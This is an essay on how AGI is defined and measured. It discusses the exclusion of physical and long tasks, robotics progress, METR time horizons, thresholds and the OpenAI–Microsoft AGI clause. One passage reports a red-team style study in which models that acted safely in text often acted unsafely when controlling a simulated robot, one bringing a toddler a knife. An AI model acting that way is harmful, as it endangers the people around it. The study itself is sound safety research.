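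Burnell and colleagues count motor control, of a body or a robot, as part of generation. They mention that touch, smell and a sense of temperature would help a system that cooks or works in a factory, but they don't discuss these senses in detail because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. A chatbot can't attempt motor tasks, and the framework doesn't specify whether it should score zero on them or skip them.

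By contrast, two of the OECD's nine scales cover object handling and robotics, and the harder Metaculus question requires a system to assemble a model car.

### Is a body part of what "intelligence" means?

People who defend leaving out physical tasks often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that having a body isn't part of what "intelligence" means, that a machine can become intelligent without one, and that the effects of AGI depend little on whether it can do physical tasks.

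The easiest claim to defend is that the meaning of "general intelligence" does not include physical ability. Someone paralysed from the neck down can still prove theorems, follow a film and comfort a friend, and few people would say they lack general intelligence.

But a robot may fail at a physical task even when its body is good enough. Remote control can show whether the hardware is at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who trains a robot to pour coffee by steering it. If the robot pours well under Flores's control and badly on its own, its actuators and sensors are good enough, but it lacks the ability to use them. An interview in Scientific American gives similar evidence about sensors, reporting that the company Physical Intelligence's robots can insert keys and spread peanut butter using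 vision alone, with no sense of force. Much of what robots lack therefore seems to belong to the mind, under Hendrycks and colleagues' own division between mind and body.

A good reason to leave out dexterity is that a person paralysed from birth may never have learned to control a hand and is still generally intelligent. But this reason applies equally to people born blind or deaf, and the AGI score tests sight and hearing.

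### Can a machine become intelligent without one?

Researchers who study embodied cognition think minds depend on having bodies. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI research focused on brains or computation often overlooks how intelligence interacts with a body and its surroundings. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence, arguing that a system with a body has goals and learns by acting on the world. The Queensland Brain Institute makes an evolutionary argument that brains help animals remember where food is and plan safe routes to it, abilities that would be little use to an animal that couldn't move.

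This may explain why animals evolved intelligence, but a machine could acquire it differently. Language models learn largely from text and images that people produced, so they may pick up secondhand much of what people learn through their bodies.

In 2026, some general-purpose models were surprisingly good at controlling robots, which would be unexpected if physical experience were essential. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and that after five iterations it painted the Golden Gate Bridge very well. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Astra was better at handling objects than the best models built specifically for robots. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 repeated tasks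 that Anthropic employees had done with a robot dog less than a year earlier. Working alone, it was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. However, the employees weren't robotics experts, and part of the difficulty was the computing problem of working out how to connect to the robot.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found a large gap between what models write and what they do. They tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these aren't real-world rates, but a model that acts safely in text can evidently still act unsafely when it controls a robot.

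Morris and colleagues allow that a system may need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. Even then, a definition of AGI wouldn't have to include physical tasks. If the set of tasks included those cognitive ones, such as predicting whether a pile of boxes will topple, a system without the necessary experience would fail them.

### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that mixes physical and cognitive work. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* describes it as making coffee in any randomly chosen home. In Wozniak's account, quoted on the blog Charcoal Design, the robot has to open the door, find the kitchen and recognise what might be a coffee machine. According to the blog, Wozniak confuses learning with problem-solving, since people don't need years of practice to find a friend's kitchen. This is a fair criticism of his explanation, but the test still checks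 whether a robot can use what it knows in a new place.

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus challenged Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029 and proposed a harder version. Wadhwa (2022), writing with Marcus in *Fortune*, words it as "Work as a competent cook in any old random kitchen". A cook has to prepare many dishes with unfamiliar equipment and whatever ingredients are there, and can't undo a mistake like burning the onions.

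*Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, an informal experiment on LessWrong, avoided the need for a robot by having the writer act as the body for Claude Sonnet 4.5, sending it photographs and following its instructions. Claude mistook cocoa powder for instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee was right beside it. It also chose to heat water in a saucepan without looking around the kitchen, which had a kettle. The writer got some coffee only after giving Claude a fair amount of help. Claude's mistakes had nothing to do with motor skill, so a set of purely cognitive tasks could include this version.

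Commenters who repeated the experiment got mixed results. GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made one plausible mistake, while Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 failed badly. One of the Claude models repeatedly told the user to press something that wasn't the power button, then suggested reporting the espresso machine as broken. The kitchens differed, so this is anecdotal evidence about which model is best. A proper comparison would also need people to give instructions from the same photographs, and one commenter suspected that people would beat Claude by less than readers might think.

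The full test also requires hands. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot that makes coffee in a busy kitchen. The robot is a single arm with seven joints that searches for a mug and works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, according to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*. It performs several of Wozniak's steps, but does not find its way around a randomly chosen home.

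### Physical work and the effects of AGI

A system that passed every cognitive test could plan a restaurant's menu, order the food and do the accounts, but the restaurant would still need a cook. Physical tasks therefore matter a lot for AGI's effect on jobs. If they took up 30% of paid working hours, a system that did all other work better than people might satisfy OpenAI's definition, which requires only "most" economically valuable work. Employers would still need people for the physical tasks.

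Hendrycks and colleagues handle this with a separate category, "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people and makes human labour economically obsolete. Unlike their definition of AGI, this category covers physical tasks. A robot that cooked as well as a person but at twice the cost wouldn't qualify. The separate category is a good answer to the complaint that the AGI score ignores manual work, but it means that a score of 100% wouldn't justify a forecast of mass unemployment.

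Some of their other categories seem to involve physical work too. "Pandemic AI" must be able to produce a pathogen as well as design it, and "Self-Sustaining AI" must operate indefinitely, which presumably requires somebody to repair its computers. A system without a body might pay or persuade people to do such work, much as Claude directed the person making coffee, but this wouldn't make their labour obsolete.

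The exclusion is also convenient for companies that sell chatbots. Morris and colleagues justify it partly on the grounds that machines lag behind in physical tasks, but this is a weak reason, because a definition that left out whatever machines were bad at would be far too easy to meet. They also take OpenAI's closure of its robotics research division in 2021 as a sign that the company's definition of AGI wasn't meant to cover robots.

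But convenience is probably not the main reason for leaving out physical tasks. Legg's definition left them out long before ChatGPT existed, and the AGI score includes memory tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero. Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, accepted the exclusion in both the AGI score and his bet with Brundage.

### General-purpose robots in 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, assessed what robots could do without human control. It placed each task at one of five stages, from early research to production deployment.

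| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable |
| Sorting packages | Validated in the lab | 95% accuracy over an hour, about four times slower than a person |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Worked in new homes, but often not at the first try |
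| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | Robots did parts of the job, but none did all of it |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | 100% success with four rigid connectors, but only on easily reached ports and at 27 seconds each |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | People had already peeled and cut the ingredients |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned one type of plank, and a person did the screwing |

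Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle was transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Robots did best where the work hardly varied. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) still called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks for robots that December.

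In the autumn, companies reported progress in getting robots to work in unfamiliar homes. Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the robot maker Figure, said that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco area and that its humanoid did chores in them without new training. Figure posted four hours of footage, an average of eight minutes per home. Bernard's *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* (2026) describes the cleaning as almost free of mishaps. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes and that it then succeeded 91% of the time in unfamiliar real homes. If a chore took ten steps, each with an independent 91% chance of success, the robot would complete it only 39% of the time.

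Robots have also become better at cooking. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes a video in which a robot cooks a burger in one continuous take and then tidies up. The video runs at four times normal speed, and one burger in a company's own demonstration is much less than Marcus's test requires. Home cleaning is closer to being a business. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that offers it as a service, although experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*).

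An independent test would be better evidence than any of these videos. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so the score partly reflects how well it learned from practice.

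### Levels of embodied AGI

*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) defines embodied AGI as AI with a body that interacts in a human-like way and does diverse, open-ended real-world tasks as well as people do. Like Morris and colleagues, Wang and Sun borrow the idea of levels from self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot can do | Comparison with driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, such as grasping objects, including in new surroundings | Controlling speed |
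| 2 | Tasks that combine several skills from a fixed set | Parking |
| 3 | Many different kinds of task, but not reliably when they are entirely new | Complex traffic, with a person monitoring |
| 4 | A broad range of tasks it has never seen | Most driving, with little human help |
| 5 | Most of what people need in daily life, with human-like social understanding | All driving, with no human help |

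In May 2025, Wang and Sun put the best robots between levels 1 and 2. Working in 30 unfamiliar homes doesn't by itself raise a robot's level, because even level 1 requires coping with new surroundings. Cooking a burger from start to finish is better evidence of level 2, since it combines many steps. To reach level 3, a single robot would have to do very different kinds of tasks, use hearing as well as sight, and adjust quickly when its instructions change.

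*From Screens to Scenes* (2025) proposes another five levels, for robots in healthcare. It allows a robot to be at different levels for perception, learning, generalization and interaction with people. It also advises against pursuing higher levels indiscriminately, which makes sense for a robot that only has to carry medicines between wards.

Wang and Sun's level 5 also requires self-awareness. A robot that cooked, cleaned and cared for people as well as any human could therefore fall short of level 5 because it lacked self-awareness, and no household task would reveal that lack.

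## Leaving out long and open-ended tasks

The main AGI frameworks include as few long tasks as physical ones, though their designers say less about why long tasks are scarce. Sample items for the AGI score include multiplying 9 × 10 × 11, writing a paragraph on the benefits of exercise, and planning a 14-day trip. The trip is a logic puzzle in which the traveller wants to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. A day of travel counts for both cities, so the answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

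A person can solve this planning problem in minutes, and a computer can mark the answer. Organising a real trip, with a cancelled flight and a friend who changes the date, could take weeks and has no answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of 100. Some tasks in their memory component last 48 hours or more, but most of that time is the wait between a few minutes of learning and a few minutes of recall.

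Burnell and colleagues' rules favour short tasks, though they also ask for some with several steps. A task that takes a month draws on nearly all ten faculties, so it can't target a single ability, as their tasks should. A large sample of people would also have to spend a month on it.

### Why test items are short

That sample would be very expensive for long tasks. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $77 an hour. At that rate, it would cost about $64,000 to have 100 people each do 100 five-minute tasks. If each task took a working month of 160 hours, the cost would be about $123 million, and each tester would need more than eight years. Giving each person only one task would cut the cost to $1.2 million but leave only one human result per task. Some people would also give up partway, and those who finished might be unusually persistent or skilled.

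Open-ended tasks are also hard to grade. Two experts may disagree about whether a business plan is good, and it may take years to find out who was right. Developers have a similar problem in training. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. A set of checkable tasks therefore tends to cover the work at which AI improves fastest.

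### How errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each with an independent chance *p* of success, and the task fails if any step fails. The chance of completing the task is then *pⁿ*.

| Steps | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

On ten-step items the two systems look similar. On 500-step tasks, one nearly always fails and the other usually succeeds.

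Unlike the agents in this model, real agents can notice and repair errors. A typing mistake in a program, for example, usually produces an error message, and the agent fixes it. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, which moves it from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes AI's progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices, and some take much longer to notice than others. Software gives quick feedback, while a company that has misjudged its customers may not find out for months.

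Failures tend to cluster on particular tasks instead of occurring independently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. Much of GPT-5's failure rate therefore came from tasks it couldn't do at all, rather than from random slips that accumulate.

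### Making duration part of the definition

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023) that a claim of AGI should include a length of time. A system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI could answer questions about a short passage, and a one-hour AGI could sit exams and write short articles. Ngo's examples of one-month tasks include founding a startup and making new scientific discoveries.

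*t*-AGI adds task length as a third dimension to the performance and generality of the Levels of AGI. This makes some disagreements easier to resolve, since two people may agree that a system is a one-hour AGI but not a one-month AGI. But *t*-AGI still has the problem of counting tasks to decide what "most" means. A system also may not master shorter tasks before longer ones, since it might beat experts at day-long programming jobs and lose to them at reading a clock face.

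Mustafa Suleyman's test uses one long task instead of tasks of different lengths. The AI would have a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. It would have to research what people want, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price and run the marketing, with a person stepping in only for approvals and similar formalities. Evaluators could check the result from the bank balance, without having to judge the quality of the work.

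A bank balance can mislead, though, because a fair bet at nine to one turns $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten, with no business skill. Three successes in a row would be much better evidence, because such bets would produce them only once in 1,000 attempts. The test also has no human baseline. Very few people could make a tenfold return in a few months, so a failure wouldn't distinguish a weak system from one as capable as an ordinary shopkeeper.

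### METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has an even chance of completing. METR finds that agents themselves are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To get the human times, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get mostly the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For the tasks that have no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

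METR then fits a curve to each system's results. It is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of a task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the system has an 80% chance of success, is always shorter than *h*. If *h* is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours when β is 1 and 30 minutes when β is ½.

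| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its tasks during this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. The Astra figure comes from METR's 20 November update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal says the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The seven-month doubling time that METR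 originally found for 2019 to 2025 is a little over threefold each year.

If a working week is 40 hours and the trend continues, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, about 20 months after Astra's release. METR would struggle to confirm this, because hardly anyone could pay enough people to spend a year on each task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) already acknowledge the difficulty in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

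### What the horizon leaves out

Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. In May METR warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added longer tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had more often guessed how long they take humans.

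The human times also add uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

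The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same increase in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

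METR says that a horizon of a week doesn't mean AI can do any week of work. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its human times are for people with little background in the project, such as a new employee or freelancer, so someone who knows the project well might finish sooner. The tasks also have clear goals and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

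A system with a week-long horizon on these tasks is therefore not yet a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense, which requires beating most experts across most cognitive work. The November update includes some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

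### Results on realistic work

Hendrycks and others behind the AGI score also helped produce the Remote Labor Index (2025), which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project took a professional more than ten hours, and human reviewers decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. GPT-5 received an AGI score of 57% that same month.

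Many projects also required specialised design software and visual judgement, so length wasn't the only reason for the gap. All the models in that comparison are also more than a year old. GPT-6 Astra does far better on other tests of practical work, scoring 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to OpenAI figures listed by AGI Society. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes the Agents' Last Exam result in its evidence on using computers. Without human times for the tasks, neither percentage shows how long a job Astra can handle.

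Epoch AI avoids some of the artificiality by testing models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

OpenAI has data on a much larger scale. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

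Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so the tasks aren't a random sample of research. If staff hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the doubling since March understates the progress. If they hold back tasks they expect the agents to get wrong, 46% is too high an estimate of how much of a researcher's work the agents could do.

Even so, a 50% chance of success on tasks of roughly three hours is far from a 50% chance on tasks of a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a wider gap at 80% success. Extrapolating METR's measurements to September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that Naam estimates from OpenAI's internal data. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratio falls to 33.

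The title of Naam's essay is an overstatement. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Naam derives that figure from a different index of AI capability, and METR's page warns against applying its horizons to ordinary jobs. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible or hopelessly unclear, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat a horizon on tidy software tasks as the length of job that a company can delegate.

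### Do memory and planning scores cover long tasks?

A defender of the batteries can reply that length isn't an ability. A long task requires memory, planning, sustained attention and checking one's work, all of which the cognitive framework lists. The framework also has separate entries for noticing and correcting errors, which are close to what METR's researchers credit for longer horizons. If the batteries measure each of these abilities well, they may not need to include long tasks.

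The results for GPT-5 count against this, at least for the AGI score. GPT-5 got full marks for planning but failed about half of the software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. Its score of zero for long-term memory storage doesn't explain those failures, because an agent can attempt a two-hour task within one session. Either the planning item is too easy to show how well a model plans a real project, or long tasks need another ability that the battery doesn't measure.

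Burnell and colleagues make a weaker claim, accepting that researchers still have to demonstrate the link between planning and performance on long tasks. Researchers could test it by measuring planning, memory and error correction in several dozen systems and checking whether those scores predict time horizons better than an overall capability score does. A strong result would justify using short tests in place of most long ones.

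Hendrycks and colleagues make the bolder prediction that a long context window can't replace lasting memory on work that takes days or weeks. Astra's week-long horizon isn't clear evidence against this, because the week is the time a person would need. An agent that works several times faster could finish in a day or so, and everything it needs to know may be available at the start. To test the prediction, researchers would need a project that no one can speed up, such as one where a client changes the requirements every week and expects the system to remember why.

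## Are the thresholds arbitrary, and who may set them?

METR could have reported the task length at which a system succeeds 60% of the time instead of 50%, and Morris and colleagues could have started their Expert level at the 85th percentile instead of the 90th. People who call such thresholds arbitrary may be making any of three complaints, each of which needs its own answer: that the cut-off could just as well be somewhere else, that nothing in the world changes when a system crosses it, or that the people who chose it benefit from the result.

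### Why the 90th percentile and not the 85th?

Nobody has a good argument for setting a threshold at 90 rather than 85, just as nobody has one for a voting age of exactly 18. Austria lets people vote at 16, and few would say that teenagers acquire political judgement on a particular birthday. The choice is arbitrary only within a range, though, since a voting age of 4 or 40 would be indefensible. Some line is necessary because testing every citizen's judgement would be expensive and easy to abuse.

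A conventional line like this works if it serves a stated purpose and people fix it in advance. Anyone who can move it after seeing the results can choose the verdict. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones would therefore record any changes and apply them only to future results, so that people can still interpret old scores. OpenAI is taking the opposite approach, according to The Decoder. Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki aim to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and say they will "define what that means" at that point.

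A definition's purpose narrows the range of reasonable thresholds. Aguilera Briones distinguishes definitions meant to give people a shared vocabulary, to support forecasts, to warn of risks and to settle public claims. A warning should come early, even if that means some false alarms. Suppose a government needs three years to prepare retraining for accountants, and AI takes one year to go from the 50th percentile of accountants to the 90th. A warning at the 50th percentile would come too late to prepare for the 90th, so the government would need to set the threshold at the level AI reaches three years before that.

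Morris and colleagues link their levels to risks, such as job losses around Expert AGI, but they didn't derive the percentiles from those risks. Their cut-offs are good enough for a shared vocabulary, but anyone who wanted to use one to trigger a law would need a separate argument for that use.

Lawmakers have set conventional thresholds for AI too. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets one for general-purpose models, not for AGI. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. No model becomes dangerous at exactly that point, but a developer can work out before training whether the extra duties will apply. However, the threshold measures the size of the training run, so it can miss a capable model trained with less computation.

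The human level may also be an arbitrary threshold. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel's view that "the human level is an arbitrary point", since there is no reason to think people are the most intelligent beings possible. That is a fair point about intelligence in general, but for an employer deciding whether to replace an accountant with software, the level of human accountants is the obvious threshold.

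### Does anything change at the line?

The best-known argument that no capability threshold marks a sudden change is AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in 2025 after OpenAI released its model o3. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which unmistakably exploded and changed world politics almost at once. They expect that AGI's arrival won't be obvious and that its effects won't be immediate.

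They argue that AI affects the economy only as companies build products around it, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and as governments adapt their laws. This took decades for electricity and computers. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. People will also move to tasks that AI has not yet automated. On safety, they distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what people allow it to do (power), so a very capable system need not control anything.

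They also doubt that a laboratory test could show whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work. An AI can't do everything a medical researcher does unless society lets it run large experiments on patients, and they think society shouldn't. On this view, people can tell only in retrospect whether a system was AGI, and a company's announcement of AGI is "not an actionable event".

This is a strong argument against expecting everything to change on the day AGI arrives, but a weaker one against having a threshold at all. A person's mind doesn't suddenly change when they turn eighteen, but the law gives them a vote. A threshold for AGI could likewise matter because people had attached a consequence to it, such as a safety audit or the end of a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that declaring AGI would have no implications for businesses. They presumably meant businesses in general, because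 at that time it would have had large implications for Microsoft.

They accept that AI could start improving itself, which might suddenly speed up progress, and they want early warning of this. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement. This seems right, since a system could automate AI research while failing the AGI score's tests of rhythm and musical judgement. Self-improvement is also a more important exception than it was in 2025, because agents now do some of OpenAI's research unaided.

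According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks that AI's abilities are too uneven for AGI to be the next big breakthrough, and that AI may already have dangerous capabilities. If so, separate thresholds for hacking and for designing pathogens would protect people better than one threshold for AGI.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a great deal of money for OpenAI and Microsoft depended on who could declare AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026)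 quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is nearly word for word the one in OpenAI's charter. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* records that OpenAI also used to state that "the board determines when we've attained AGI".

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, interprets the clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity. On this reading, Microsoft could profit from anything short of AGI, but AGI would be too important to belong to one company. The charter's definition was far too vague to determine when AGI had been reached.

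| Date | Who judged AGI, or how | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, using its charter's definition | Microsoft's licence, which excluded AGI |
| 2023, according to press reports | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's licence |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
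| April 2026 | No test mentioned | Fixed dates: licence until 2032, payments until 2030 |

The profit test comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors, which The Information reported on in December 2024. Neither company's public statements include the test. The $100 billion was roughly the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

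Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but they depend on much besides what a system can do. If three companies sold equally capable AGI systems, competition might keep each one's profits far below $100 billion. But a chatbot with a billion subscribers paying $10 a month would bring in $120 billion a year. If a fifth of that were profit, its owner would pass the $100 billion test in just over four years, even if the chatbot never improved.

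Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was said to be worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. That October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel would verify any such declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the standard they would use. A declaration would also matter less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. But its rights to research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

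In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account of its governance, doesn't mention a board decision on AGI.

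OpenAI described the new agreement as more predictable, but Aguilera Briones points out that the companies haven't said whether they found the AGI trigger unworkable. A fixed date, 2032, avoids disputes over whether the trigger has been met. But it doesn't serve the clause's apparent purpose, because Microsoft will have a licence to AGI if OpenAI builds it before then.

### The claims of September 2026

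On 3 September 2026, just over four months after the clause disappeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age, he also said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", perhaps to this model, and stressed Astra's skill at operating a computer. In an interview quoted by AGI Society, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips and is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

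A reporter asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI. According to Huxiu, Brockman replied that the word was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Shortly before, Altman had said that OpenAI wasn't quite there, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had said that OpenAI was 80% of the way, though it is unclear what he was measuring. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

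Since neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, AGI Society assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus-Brundage tasks. It found that none of them was generally accepted, and nobody had tested Astra on some of the abilities they cover. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

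Some experts objected to the lack of a definition. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". OpenAI has defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

Musser found that other people's definitions led to opposite conclusions. Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first large language models, which would make Brockman several years late. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models and use much less computing power, and by that standard Brockman was too early. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

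Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree about what "AGI" means, so they would still disagree however capable the next model was. This undercuts Huxiu's argument, which takes the disagreement as proof that AGI hasn't arrived and assumes that a real arrival would end it.

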